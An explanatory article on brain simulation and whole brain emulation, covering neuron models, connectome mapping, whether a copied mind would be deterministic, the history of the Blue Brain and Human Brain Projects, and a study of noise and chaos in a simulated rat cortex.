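# Brain simulation projects and whether a copied mind would be predictable

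## Simulation, emulation and determinism

Brain simulation is the attempt to reproduce, in a computer or on specially designed chips, how the neurons of a brain work together. The models range from the 302 neurons of a small worm to networks of 86 billion, about as many as a human brain has. Some builders want to test theories of the brain or drugs, and some have the eventual goal of copying a particular person's brain and running it as software. This is called whole brain emulation or, informally, "uploading". Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) gave the field a roadmap and much of its vocabulary in *Whole Brain Emulation*. They proposed scanning one brain in fine detail and using the scan to build a model accurate enough to act much as the original did.

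The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), a survey of progress since that roadmap, traces the idea back to Louis Lapicque's mathematics of nerve excitation in 1907 and to a small learning network that Marvin Minsky and Dean Edmonds built in 1951 from vacuum tubes and motorised potentiometers. In *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web edition of the survey, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Still, in *How far are we from human brain simulation*, written for the Allen Institute, a research institute in Seattle, Muir (2026) said that scientists could re-create the brain function of a small animal within several years, and that a human emulation might come within the lifetime of people now alive.

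Ordinary software is deterministic, meaning that a given starting state and input can lead to only one course of events. A person does not seem to work this way. Whether a running copy of a mind would be as predictable as a spreadsheet depends on what the model includes and on what "less deterministic" means, since the phrase covers several largely unrelated properties.

### Neurons, spikes and synapses

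A neuron is a cell that signals electrically. At rest, its inside is at a negative voltage relative to the surrounding fluid, typically about −65 millivolts (mV, thousandths of a volt). Input from other cells raises or lowers this voltage. If it rises past a threshold, the neuron produces a spike, a pulse of about a millisecond that travels down the axon, the cell's output fibre. A neuron's spikes are all about the same size, so it transmits information mostly through whether and when it fires.

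A synapse is where an axon meets another neuron. At most synapses, an arriving spike releases a chemical that raises the voltage of the receiving cell (an excitatory synapse) or lowers it (an inhibitory one). This release is a matter of chance, so the same synapse may transmit one spike and fail on the next. Synapses also grow stronger or weaker with experience, and new ones form while others disappear, which neuroscientists call plasticity. In neuromodulation, chemicals such as dopamine alter how whole groups of neurons respond. Sandberg and Bostrom counted more than 200 known neuromodulators in 2008.

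The human brain has 86 billion neurons, with about 69 billion in the cerebellum, at the back of the head, and only 16 billion in the cerebral cortex. Estimates of the number of synapses range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, which shows how much basic data about the brain's components is still missing.

### Recording, mapping and running

An emulation project must record what neurons do, map how they connect, and build and run a model that uses both.

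Researchers record neurons mainly with calcium imaging or electrodes. In calcium imaging, they genetically alter neurons to light up with the calcium that accompanies activity, and film them through a microscope. They can follow up to about a million neurons at once in mouse cortex, but usually at 1 to 30 frames a second, which is too slow to catch individual spikes in many kinds of neuron. Electrodes time spikes to the millisecond but reach only hundreds or a few thousand cells. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons simultaneously at single-neuron resolution. Recordings of larval zebrafish come closest, at about 80% of the brain.

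Researchers map a brain after death to produce a connectome, which records which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses. They preserve the tissue, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph the slices in an electron microscope. Software then follows every fibre from one image to the next, but it sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or fuses two into one, and people have to find and repair these errors. Repairing the local part of a single mouse neuron's axon can take about 40 hours. Complete connectomes exist for the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. A mapped human sample of about the same size amounts to 0.00007% of the brain.

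To run a simulation, modellers must turn the map of a brain's connections into equations and put numbers into them. The map shows where cells touch, but current connectomes lack labels for the key proteins, so modellers have to infer much of how strongly a synapse acts and how a cell responds to input. Recordings of neural activity narrow the possible values, though *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* (2025), a post with the survey's revised summary, warns that passive recording alone has trouble singling out one set. Experimenters learn more by switching on a chosen neuron with light and watching which others respond. A model of a whole brain also needs sensory input and something to move, so many projects connect it to a simulated body. The companion sheet *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* identifies the shortage of good experimental data as the main obstacle,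 ahead of hardware and algorithms.

### What separates an emulation from a simulation

People use "brain simulation" loosely, for any running model of neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom use "simulation" more strictly, for a model that reproduces a system's outward results. They call a model an "emulation" if it also reproduces the system's internal causes, at some suitable level of description. The distinction matters for any claim that somebody has "copied" a brain.

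They give a mathematical version in a footnote. Let a system have a state x(t), a rule f that turns the current state and the input I into the next state, and a rule g that reads the output off the state:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A model has its own state X and its own rules F and G. It simulates the system if it produces the same outputs, within some tolerance, when started in nearly the same state and given the same inputs. It emulates the system if, in addition, F is the same as the system's rule f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. So two models can agree on every output checked so far even if only one is an emulation, and the difference would show up only in untested situations.

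The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* keeps this distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up a plausible one, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, so a great many different brains are compatible with the same diary. The claim about the emulation is a prediction, since nobody has emulated a human brain.

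People in the field disagree about what counts as a brain simulation. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, an introduction by the survey's lead, Schons, calls large language models very successful brain simulations. *Building Brains on a Computer*, the survey's companion essay from Asimov Press, says they are not brain simulators because their architecture differs from the brain's. The first usage fits the definition above, since a simulation need not share the brain's architecture.

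The definition depends heavily on the phrase "at some suitable level". Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail, from large functional modules through individual spiking neurons and ion channels down to single molecules and quantum states. In an informal poll at their 2007 workshop, most participants expected emulation to need a level of detail somewhere between spiking networks and the cell's metabolism. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that whole brain emulation is infeasible unless there is a level below which finer detail stops mattering for what the brain does.

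In their survey, Zanichelli and colleagues define a "minimal brain emulation" as the threshold for a model to qualify as a candidate. The model must include approximately all neurons, follow an accurate synapse-level connectome, distinguish cell types, use at least point neurons (model neurons with no shape, usually just one voltage each) and work on the timescale of spikes. A model can meet all these criteria and still represent the brain inaccurately, because accuracy is measured separately. Schons uses a more demanding standard, which he calls biologically faithful emulation.

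| | Minimal brain emulation (Zanichelli and colleagues) | Biologically faithful emulation (Schons) |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | approximately all | all |
| Wiring | accurate synapse-level connectome | verified wiring diagram |
| Cell types | a diversity of types | diverse types, including non-neural cells |
| Neuron model | point neurons or better | detailed multi-compartment neurons |
| Timing | scale of spiking | milliseconds |
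| Plasticity | not on the list | full growth and pruning of connections |
| Neuromodulation | not on the list | interacting systems with feedback |
| Body | not on the list | virtual body |

Given the gaps in the middle column, a model whose synapses never change could count as a minimal emulation. It would be an odd copy of a mind, since it could not form lasting memories through its wiring.

No existing model comes close to what the right-hand column describes. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* scores models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions. None scores highly on all ten, and some features appear in no model. The twelve landmark models on the summary sheet tend to be strongest on connectivity and weakest on checks against behaviour. The report's full text applies the term "whole brain" to models with at least 90% of the animal's neurons, while the web edition sets the threshold at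 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. The 90% figure is the relevant one for models, though many projects use the term for less.

### Model neurons

Most large simulations use a point neuron called the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Its voltage V follows one equation:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I

The term −(V − V_rest) is the leak, which pulls the voltage back towards its resting value. The term R·I is the drive, which is the input current times the membrane resistance, in millivolts. The time constant τ sets how fast the voltage responds. The equation does not itself produce spikes, so the modeller adds a rule that counts a spike and returns V to the reset value when V reaches the threshold.

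Take τ = 20 ms, rest and reset at −65 mV, a threshold of −50 mV and a steady drive of 20 mV. Without a threshold the voltage would rise along

V(t) = −65 + 20(1 − e^(−t/20))

and level off at −45 mV. It meets the threshold when it has climbed 15 of those 20 mV, that is, when 20e^(−t/20) = 5. Solving for t gives 20 ln(20/5) = 27.7 ms. Then V resets and the climb starts again, so this neuron fires about 36 times a second with perfect regularity.

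Near the threshold, small changes in drive have a large effect on the neuron's firing. With a drive of 15.1 mV, the interval between spikes is 20 ln(15.1/0.1), or about 100 ms, which gives ten spikes a second. With a drive of 14.9 mV, the voltage levels off at −50.1 mV and the neuron never fires. A difference of 0.2 mV therefore determines whether the neuron fires steadily or not at all, and in a network every extra or missing spike changes the input of other neurons.

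A computer solves the equation in small time steps. With steps of 0.1 ms, the first step of the example adds (0.1/20) × 20 = 0.1 mV and takes the voltage from −65 to −64.9 mV. For a network, the program does the same for every neuron, passes each new spike through the synapses as a small input to the receiving cells, and moves on to the next step. Nothing in this procedure is random unless someone adds a random element.

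Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a more detailed model in 1952, in which the equations themselves produce the spike, without a reset rule. They described the membrane's sodium and potassium channels with three extra variables that record how far the channels have opened or closed, each with its own equation. As the voltage rises, sodium channels open and let in current that raises it further. A moment later they shut, potassium channels open, and the voltage falls back. A multi-compartment model also represents the neuron's shape. It divides the branching cell into short segments, each with its own voltage and channels, and lets current flow between neighbours, so the neuron's response depends on where each synapse sits and which inputs arrive close together. The extra detail requires more arithmetic and, worse, many more numbers that somebody has to measure or guess. More biological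 detail does not by itself make a model less deterministic. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations determine the course of the voltage as fully as the simpler model does.

### Four things "less deterministic" can mean

People who call a brain model less deterministic than ordinary software may mean that nobody wrote explicit rules for its behaviour, that its dynamics are chaotic, that it includes random events, or that its hardware does not reproduce a run exactly.

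Unwritten behaviour is the mildest of these. The program calculates how voltages change over time and contains no line about recognising a face or disliking a colleague. If the model does such things, they arise from the wiring. Sandberg and Bostrom count this in favour of emulation, because a team would need only a database of the parts and the local rules by which they change, with little understanding of the whole. They also accept that a team could know every component and still not understand how the components produce intelligence. Such a system can constantly surprise its makers because they lack that understanding, but it is still deterministic and will do the same thing if it is restarted from the same state with the same input.

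A model that includes random events is stochastic, which means that the same starting state can lead to different outcomes. A modeller might, for example, let each synapse transmit only half of the time, as some real ones do. But most programs draw their random numbers from a formula that needs a starting number, called the seed. A toy version multiplies the last number by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after division by 16, and the synapse transmits whenever the result is below 8. Seed 7 produces 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, so the synapse transmits twice, fails three times and transmits again. Seed 2 produces 13, 4, 7, 6, 1, 8, so it fails once, transmits four times and fails again. Starting again with seed 7 always gives the first pattern. Real generators run much longer before they repeat, but the principle is the same. Engineers who record the seed can therefore replay a strange episode as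 often as they like, while an observer without the seed can state only the odds.

Critics of emulation sometimes object that computers are deterministic while brains contain true randomness or free will. Sandberg and Bostrom respond to the point about randomness by proposing to add enough noise to the model. They grant that chance matters in real neurons, because some processes in a synapse involve so few molecules that single random collisions can decide the outcome. Noise can even help by lifting a faint signal over a threshold. They see no reason why the noise would have to be "true", and they think it very unlikely that an emulation needs more than a good pseudorandom number generator. If it did, a physical device could supply random numbers from quantum events, but the run could then be repeated only if someone had stored the numbers. On free will, they say only that there is no evidence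 that an indeterministic element is needed, which is weaker than showing that none exists.

Chaos works the other way round. A chaotic system contains no chance at all, and yet prediction fails, because small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. If two runs begin a distance d₀ apart, then for as long as the difference remains small it follows, on average,

d(t) = d₀ e^(t/T)

where T is the time in which the difference grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. Here is an example with invented numbers. Two copies of a network start with voltages that differ by one millionth of a millivolt, and T is 20 ms. The difference reaches 1 mV after 20 ln(1,000,000), or about 276 ms. Better measurement hardly helps. If somebody measures the starting state a thousand times more precisely, the forecast lasts only 138 ms longer, and each further thousandfold improvement buys the same 138 ms. If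 instead the scan of a brain is off by a tenth of a millivolt, which would be a superb scan, the copy and the original are 1 mV apart after 46 ms.

The deterministic program in this example will still go through exactly the same states whenever it starts from exactly the same stored numbers. But someone who has only an approximate starting state, or a slightly different copy, can't reliably predict the outcome. Someone with the exact state can find out what the program will do by running it, and there may be no quicker way. A simulation can therefore be unpredictable without any randomness, as the chaotic network is, and the seeded synapse shows that a process that is random by design can still be repeated exactly.

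How chaotic brains are is an empirical question, and measurements on simulated cortex provide some evidence. Sandberg and Bostrom thought chaos very plausible, since systems of just three neurons can be chaotic, and they cited experiments in which stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's decision about what it had sensed. However, a 1 mV difference in some cells is a much smaller change than a different decision, and the formula doesn't show whether one leads to the other.

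The repeatability assumed so far can fail if the hardware does not repeat a run exactly. Analogue chips, which represent a model's voltages by actual voltages in a circuit, pick up heat noise and differ slightly from one unit to the next. Digital machines can also fail to repeat a run, because they round numbers and the order of addition can therefore change the result. For example, in standard computer arithmetic (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. When thousands of processors send each other spikes and add them up in whatever order they arrive, two runs of the same program with the same seed can differ in the last digit. Nobody would notice this in an ordinary calculation, but in a chaotic network the difference grows. For a voltage near −65 mV, a difference in the last digit is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ mV, and with the invented T of 20 ms it would reach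 1 mV in about 640 ms. Programmers can prevent this by forcing a fixed order of addition, which usually slows the program.

Chaos also complicates the definition of emulation. The strict version in the footnote requires a model to stay within a tolerance of the original, which no model of a chaotic system can do for long. Sandberg and Bostrom noticed this and suggested a softer standard, in which the model's errors are smaller than the brain's own noise, so that its course is practically indistinguishable from one the original might have taken. They argue that real brains maintain meaningful states despite their noise, and that a good copy should too. This seems right, but it means that a copy can only be expected to do the sort of thing the person might have done. Testing even that would require comparing many runs of the copy with a person who lives through each moment once.

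## The Blue Brain Project and the Human Brain Project

In May 2005 Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), launched the Blue Brain Project with the computer company IBM. He wanted to build a brain from the bottom up by modelling neurons and synapses in as much measured detail as possible, connecting them and observing how the whole system behaved. According to *The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels*, a history of the field, the project grew out of a conviction that modellers did not need to know everything about the brain before they began. The team started with a neocortical column, a cylinder of cortex about a millimetre in size that contains tens of thousands of neurons. Some neuroscientists regard the column as the cortex's basic working unit.

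Markram's public estimates grew bolder within a few years. In 2006, according to Boston University's *Mind over matter*, he said the eventual goal was a software replica of the human brain, but that it might not be finished "in our lifetime". Two years later he told Lehrer (2008), in *Out of the Blue*, that the column was built and running and that "we just have to scale it up". On 22 July 2009, at TEDGlobal in Oxford, he described the mission as building "a detailed, realistic computer model of the human brain". At the end of the talk, which appears in the documentary *In Silico* (transcript from Film Platform, 2024), he said "we can do it within 10 years" and promised to send a hologram to talk to the audience if the project succeeded.

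Markram had promised both a detailed model of a brain and a hologram that could hold a conversation. Anatomists could judge the model by comparing its cells and wiring with real tissue, but conversation would need cognition, and a model could match the tissue without coming close to that. He later conceded in National Geographic's *Will we ever simulate the brain* that he was partly to blame for people believing that his model would "eventually speak or do something interesting". Yet when Dharmendra Modha of IBM announced in November 2009 that his team had simulated a cat's brain, using much simpler neurons than Blue Brain's, Markram, according to Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*, called the work a "hoax" and a "scam".

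### The Human Brain Project and the open letter

In January 2013 the European Commission chose the Human Brain Project as one of its two "flagship" research projects, each with a nominal budget of 1 billion euros over ten years. The project started that October with Markram as coordinator. *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* (Frégnac and Laurent, 2014) quotes official descriptions expressing the hope that the project would "gain fundamental insights into what it means to be human", produce treatments for brain diseases and lead to new kinds of computer. Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014) described the central aim as simulating the human brain, with tens of billions of neurons and tens of trillions of connections.

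Frégnac and Laurent explain that the European Commission would pay a core team about 430 million euros of the Human Brain Project's planned billion-euro budget, and that most of the rest had to come from scientists who raised money elsewhere, largely from national and regional funders, and whom the project's management then accepted as partners. The project ultimately cost about 607 million euros, of which the European Union paid 406 million.

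Many neuroscientists joined despite their doubts, hoping that the details would improve as the work went on. But in spring 2014 the project's leaders announced plans for a second phase with much less experimental neuroscience. They had dropped research on monkeys and intended to dissolve the part of the project that studied cognition, whose 18 principal investigators all resigned. On 7 July 2014, 154 European neuroscientists sent the Commission the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014), which supported the aim of understanding the brain but objected to the project's course. The signatories refused to take part in the planned partner projects, which seriously threatened the budget because it depended on partners. By September the letter had more than 750 signatures.

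According to New Electronics' *Human Brain Project responds to open letter*, the project's members replied that its fundamental objective was "to serve the neuroscience, medical and computing communities worldwide". A defender quoted in the BBC report *Neuroscientists attack 'off-course' human brain project* described it as "a computing project", paid for from information technology funds. Zachary Mainen, one of the letter's organisers, called this description "sleight of hand", because the project had won public support as neuroscience and its partners would draw on national science budgets. He had a point, because the new description made the goal much easier to reach. A project that provides tools for researchers can succeed without simulating a human brain.

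The Commission said on 18 July that it was confident of meeting the objections, according to European Sources Online's *EC ‘confident’ in human brain project* (2014). But the critics also objected to how the project was run. Three scientists held most of the power, and two worked at EPFL, which coordinated the project. Wolfgang Marquardt, the head of the Jülich research centre in Germany, led a mediation committee, which sided with the critics on most points in March 2015. It recommended narrower goals, shared management and a return of cognitive neuroscience. The project dissolved its three-man executive board around the same time, which ended Markram's leadership. Katrin Amunts, who maps the human brain at Jülich, became its scientific head in 2016, and the work shifted towards atlases, data and shared software.

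### How the 2015 model works

Blue Brain continued in Lausanne as a separate project. In October 2015, Markram, Muller and colleagues published *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*, which presented a model of 0.29 cubic millimetres of cortex from two-week-old rats, in a region that processes touch from the hind limb. The model has about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. A human brain has about 2.7 million times as many neurons.

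The team began by recording from more than 14,000 neurons in slices of living tissue and staining them. Only 2,052 stained well enough for experts to classify by shape. The team traced 1,009 of these in three dimensions and distinguished 55 shape types. For a few rare types they had no usable tracing, so they used one of the same type from a neighbouring layer. They also made variants of the traced cells by slightly changing the angles and lengths of branches, because a model with thousands of identical cells would be unrealistic.

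Next the team gave the shapes electrical behaviour. They injected test currents into more than 3,900 real neurons and sorted the responses into 11 firing patterns, such as steady firing, bursts and stuttering. Combining shape and firing pattern gave 207 types of neuron. For each type, the team took a traced neuron, divided it into compartments and spread up to 13 kinds of ion channel over it. An optimisation program then searched for the channel densities that best reproduced measured features such as the height and frequency of spikes. The team tested the resulting models with currents not used for fitting and kept the roughly 40% that responded within the range of real cells.

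To decide how many neurons the model needed, they measured how densely cells fill the cortex. Their block has the volume of a cylinder with a radius of 0.21 mm and a height of 2.082 mm, and they counted 108,662 neurons per cubic millimetre:

π × 0.21² × 2.082 ≈ 0.288 mm³

0.288 × 108,662 ≈ 31,300 neurons

A program placed the cells at random positions within their layers and gave each cell a shape drawn at random from the 8% that best fit its position.

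The project had to infer the model's wiring because no one had mapped the connections in this tissue. The program looked for every place where an axon came close enough to touch a dendrite, one of the branches on which a neuron receives input. It found about 638 million such places, far too many to all be synapses, because neurons often touch without forming one. So the program removed some contacts at random, then deleted connections with too few contacts, and finally deleted more connections at random until the spacing of synapses along the axons matched measurements. About 6% of the contacts remained. The result statistically resembles rat cortex but does not reproduce the wiring of any actual rat. The model would therefore fall short of a minimal brain emulation even if it covered the whole brain instead of a tiny part.

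Finally, the team sorted the synapses into six types by how they respond to spikes in quick succession, which weaken some synapses and strengthen others. The model's 207 kinds of neuron could form 27,625 kinds of connection, too many to measure, so the team used general rules for those without data. One rule, for example, was that all connections between pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, weaken when spikes arrive in quick succession. The team also made transmission random, with an average failure rate of 11% across connection types, and later experiments on the model examined how much this noise matters.

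### What the model reproduced

Markram and colleagues ran the model on a supercomputer and varied the calcium in the simulated fluid around the cells. Calcium makes synapses more likely to transmit. Laboratories usually keep brain slices at a calcium concentration of 2 millimolar (mM), about twice the level in a living animal. At 2 mM the model's neurons fired together in bursts about once a second. At 1 mM the bursts disappeared and the neurons fired irregularly, mostly out of step. The team then recorded from real slices at both levels and saw the same change. This is probably the best evidence in the paper, because the team ran the simulation first, and the recordings could have shown it was wrong.

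They also compared the model with published experiments on living animals, without adjusting its parameters to fit the results. In one test they imitated the flick of a single whisker by sending one pulse down 60 input fibres. Most responses came within 10 to 20 milliseconds and inhibitory neurons generally fired first, as in rats, but fewer of the model's cells fell quiet after the pulse. In another test, groups of three neurons fired in repeating sequences that earlier researchers had seen in rat cortex. The model also contained "choristers", neurons that tend to fire when those around them do, and "soloists", which don't, though its share of choristers was somewhat too high. It did not reproduce the slow alternation between active and silent periods that neuroscientists observe in living cortex.

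The paper's claim to have done this "without parameter tuning" needs some qualification, because the team tuned the synapses before comparing the model with living animals. When the synapses were given their published strengths, the voltage changes in the receiving cells were too small, so the team raised the strengths until the voltages matched, roughly threefold for excitatory connections and twofold for inhibitory ones. The corrected model then agreed moderately well with measurements of ten other connection types (a correlation of 0.6).

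The team could also choose the calcium level. They ran all the comparisons with living animals near the point where the network switches between synchronous and irregular firing, and when they lowered calcium to 1.0 mM, the repeating sequences vanished. Markram and colleagues take this to mean that living cortex works close to the switching point. They may be right, but a skeptic could describe calcium as one more adjustable parameter, set where the model works best.

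The block also receives little of its normal input. The team estimated that a volume of cortex this size contains about 184 million synapses, close to a count of 182 million from electron microscopy. Only about 20% of these synapses come from neurons inside the block. The model replaces the rest with little more than a steady current into each cell and, in some experiments, input fibres from the thalamus, which relays sensory signals. It also leaves out plasticity, neuromodulation and glia, the brain's non-neural cells. A block of tissue that cannot learn and lacks most of its normal input could not be expected to show cognition, and the team did not claim that it did.

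### Building a brain from the bottom up

Frégnac and Laurent had argued in 2014 that large simulations make little sense unless they are constrained by data and test precise hypotheses. In their view, the Human Brain Project lacked a detailed connectome to guide the wiring, a common format for combining measurements made under different conditions and, worst of all, biological hypotheses for the simulations to test. Peter Dayan, who directed a computational neuroscience unit at University College London, called the plan to build towards a larger simulation of the human brain "radically premature".

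The project's supporters pointed out that biologists had once criticised the Human Genome Project too, and had been wrong. Frégnac and Laurent answered that the genome project had a well-defined goal and mostly technical problems. This seems to be the main point of disagreement. Geneticists know they have finished reading a genome when they have read every letter, but nobody can say when a simulated brain is finished. Simulating a brain "in as much detail as possible" has no natural end, and a modeller without a theory of what a column computes cannot tell whether a simulated column computes it. In the 2015 model, for example, the neurons fire in realistic patterns, but neuroscientists do not agree on what those patterns are for.

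Markram's defence was that integrating the data is how to find out what is missing. If modellers can predict unmeasured values from measured ones, experimenters need to collect only the data that the predictions depend on, and they can use failed predictions to decide where to look next. A good example in the 2015 paper is the team's discovery that earlier estimates of 40,000 to 80,000 neurons per cubic millimetre were too low to account for the number of synapses in the tissue. They counted again and found nearly 109,000. The correction to synaptic strength is a weaker example, because the team changed the values to make the model fit, although other groups had independently concluded that the published strengths were too low.

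On this narrower question Markram has the stronger case, since trying to fit everything together did expose errors that separate studies had missed. That supports using bottom-up modelling to check neuroscience, but it offers little support for the 2009 promise, which also assumed that cognition would appear once enough of the parts were modelled correctly. No Blue Brain model has tested that assumption, and critics have not refuted it.

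### Larger models of rat cortex and hippocampus

Blue Brain's researchers later built a model of a much larger piece of rat cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and more than 13 billion synapses. They published it in two parts in January 2026, after the project had closed. The model covers eight neighbouring areas and includes the longer connections between them, so it supplies some of the input that the 2015 block lacked. A human brain has about 20,000 times as many neurons.

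The larger model also let the team check the main shortcut used in 2015, which was to infer connections from where branches touch. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)* (Reimann, Bolaños-Puchet and colleagues, 2026) reports that the shortcut correctly predicts which parts of other cells one major class of inhibitory neurons connects to. It fails for two other classes, which connect more selectively than the positions of their branches would suggest. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a version rewired with targeting rules taken from electron microscopy. Critics had said that a simulation needed a connectome to guide it, and they were right about part of the wiring, but the modellers could identify that part only by building the model and comparing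 it with the new maps.

The project also moved beyond the cortex. *Community-based reconstruction and simulation of a full-scale model of the rat hippocampus* (Romani, Antonietti and colleagues, 2024) describes a full-size model of CA1, a region important for memory and navigation. The model included the effects of acetylcholine, a neuromodulator, which began to fill one of the gaps in the 2015 model. The researchers used it mainly to study rhythms in the region's activity, and it does not form memories or navigate.

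### What survives of the two projects

Ten years after Markram's talk, Orbiter (2019) wrote, "He did not succeed." The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 without a simulated human brain. Blue Brain ended in December 2024. By then its stated aim had become a digital reconstruction of the mouse brain, but it did not complete a working model of the whole brain. Other groups have since run networks with as many neurons as a human brain, but with far simpler neurons.

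Both projects did better at the more modest goal of serving other researchers. *The neocortical microcircuit collaboration portal* (Ramaswamy, Courcol and colleagues, 2015) describes the public website where Blue Brain published the 2015 model's data and neuron models. Blue Brain also released its software as open source, including BluePyOpt, which fits electrical models to recordings, and CoreNEURON, a faster version of the simulator. In 2018 it added an atlas that estimates the number, type and position of cells in 737 regions of the mouse brain. The Open Brain Institute, a non-profit in Switzerland, took over many of Blue Brain's models and tools and opened them to outside users in 2025. EBRAINS, based in Brussels, maintains the Human Brain Project's atlases, data and simulation services, with further European funding through 2026.

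The Human Brain Project's most direct medical application is the Virtual Epileptic Patient, a method that Viktor Jirsa and his colleagues developed in Marseille. Drugs fail to control epilepsy in about a third of patients, and some of these patients can have surgery if doctors can find the tissue where the seizures start. Jirsa's team uses brain scans to build a network of the patient's brain regions and the fibres between them. A few equations for each region describe how it can switch between normal activity and a seizure. The team adjusts how easily each region switches until the model's seizures resemble those recorded from the patient, and can then simulate the effect of removing a region. A French clinical trial called EPINOV, planned for 356 patients, set out to test whether the method improves the results of surgery, but its results were not available when the Human Brain Project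 ended.

These epilepsy models treat each brain region as a single unit that stands for many millions of cells, without simulating individual neurons, and they have to reproduce only the start and spread of a seizure. Surgeons can check the predictions against what happens after an operation, so the models address the kind of precise, testable question that Frégnac and Laurent had found missing from the larger simulation.

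## A piece of simulated cortex with its noise switched on and off

Blue Brain's researchers also used their 2015 model of rat cortex to test how deterministic such a detailed network is. Neurons in an animal's cortex usually respond differently each time it receives the same stimulus. The variation could come from chance events inside the cells, from chaos in the network, or from input unknown to the experimenter, such as signals from other parts of the brain. Nobody can separate these causes in a living animal, because that would require recording every input to a patch of cortex and switching off the randomness of its synapses. A modeller can do both, and Nolte, Reimann and colleagues did so in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (2019), using a version of the model with 31,346 neurons, 7.8 million connections and about 36 million synapses.

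### Where the noise comes from

Most of the noise arises at synapses, where the axon stores its transmitter in small packets called vesicles and often fails to release one when a spike arrives. In slices of tissue, synapses between one type of large pyramidal cell succeed about half the time. In a living animal, where the calcium level is lower, the estimate is about 10%.

In the model, each synapse holds a single vesicle. When a spike arrives and the vesicle is ready, the program draws a random number to decide whether to release it, with a probability that depends on how recently the synapse was last active. After a release, the synapse stays empty for a random time, during which spikes have no effect. The probability that it is still empty after a time t is e^(−t/τ). If τ were 200 ms, a made-up value, the synapse would have a 61% chance of still being empty 100 ms after a release.

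Synapses also release vesicles spontaneously, without a spike. In the model, each synapse does this at random moments, at an average rate set for that synapse. Ion channels add further noise by opening and closing at random. The team included this randomness only in 1,137 inhibitory neurons, which belong to types that fire irregularly in slices even when the experimenter injects a steady current. For these cells, the program tracks the number of open potassium channels and picks at random how many open or close at each step. The other types fire regularly enough in slices that the team could reproduce their firing without random channels.

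The team fitted the synaptic noise to recordings from pairs of connected neurons, and the channel noise to recordings from single neurons injected with current. They also added a very weak random current to every cell and could later increase it to imitate noise sources missing from the model.

Every synapse has two random number generators, one for failures and one for spontaneous release, for a total of about 73 million. Each generator starts from a seed, so the team could repeat any sequence of chance events exactly or change one kind of noise at a time.

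### Restarting from the same moment

Nolte and colleagues ran the network without any outside stimulus, saved its complete state at one moment, and resumed from there twice with different random seeds, so the two runs differed only in their later chance events. They repeated this from 40 saved states. For each neuron, they measured how far apart the voltages in the two runs were and how closely they rose and fell together (their correlation).

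Within 20 ms the average voltage difference had passed half of its final value. That final value was the same as between two runs with no shared past, so by then it no longer mattered that the runs had started from an identical state. Over the first 40 ms, the remaining similarity roughly followed

s(t) = e^(−t/τ)

where s is 1 for identical runs and 0 for runs that are as different as unrelated ones. The time constant τ was 22.7 ms for the size of the voltage difference and 11.5 ms for the correlation. After 40 ms, these values leave about 17% of the similarity in size and 3% of the similarity in correlation. The formula is only an approximation, and the team could still detect a faint trace of the shared start for about 400 ms. The constants also differ in meaning from the T used earlier for chaotic growth, because here millions of synapses keep adding new differences.

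When two runs started from the same state, the number of times each neuron fired differed much less than the timing of its spikes. If a neuron fired entirely at random, at an average of nine spikes a second, its count in any one second would typically differ from nine by about three. The counts of most neurons in the model varied far less, probably because neurons become harder to excite after firing and synapses weaken with repeated use. If the rest of the brain responds mainly to how often neurons fire, two runs could have completely different voltages and still have much the same effect on it.

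The speed of divergence hardly depended on the size of the model. When the team surrounded the block with six more like it, for a total of about 220,000 neurons, the voltages in the central block diverged only slightly faster. Changing the calcium level, which shifts the balance between excitation and inhibition, also made little difference.

### Chaos without any noise

To find out whether the network would diverge without noise, the team gave both runs the same random numbers and added one extra spike to a single neuron in one of them. The runs still diverged, more slowly than with noise but to a similar final difference in voltage. The team then tried a weaker disturbance by injecting a current of one picoampere (a trillionth of an ampere) into every neuron for a tenth of a millisecond, which was close to the smallest change the software could handle. This altered the spike times of only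 about 108 of the 31,346 neurons, and most of the shifts were shorter than 0.05 ms. Even so, the voltages eventually differed by about as much as before, so the network is chaotic even without noise.

With fixed seeds, an extra spike at a synapse changes which random number each later spike gets. Suppose a synapse draws the numbers 6, 1, 8 and so on, and transmits when the number is below 8. An extra spike uses up the 6, so the next spike gets the 1 and the one after that gets the 8. The network could then appear chaotic only because the extra spike had reshuffled its "random" events. To check for this, the team repeated the test with synapses that involve no chance and release a calculated fraction of their transmitter at each spike. The runs diverged in much the same way.

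The team also separated the noise from the network's response to it. They disconnected the neurons and fed each one the spikes it had received in an earlier run, so that a change in one cell could no longer reach the others. An extra spike now caused only a small, brief disturbance. Noise at the synapses still made the voltages diverge quickly, but the final difference was smaller than in the connected network. So the noise constantly produces small differences, and the network amplifies them.

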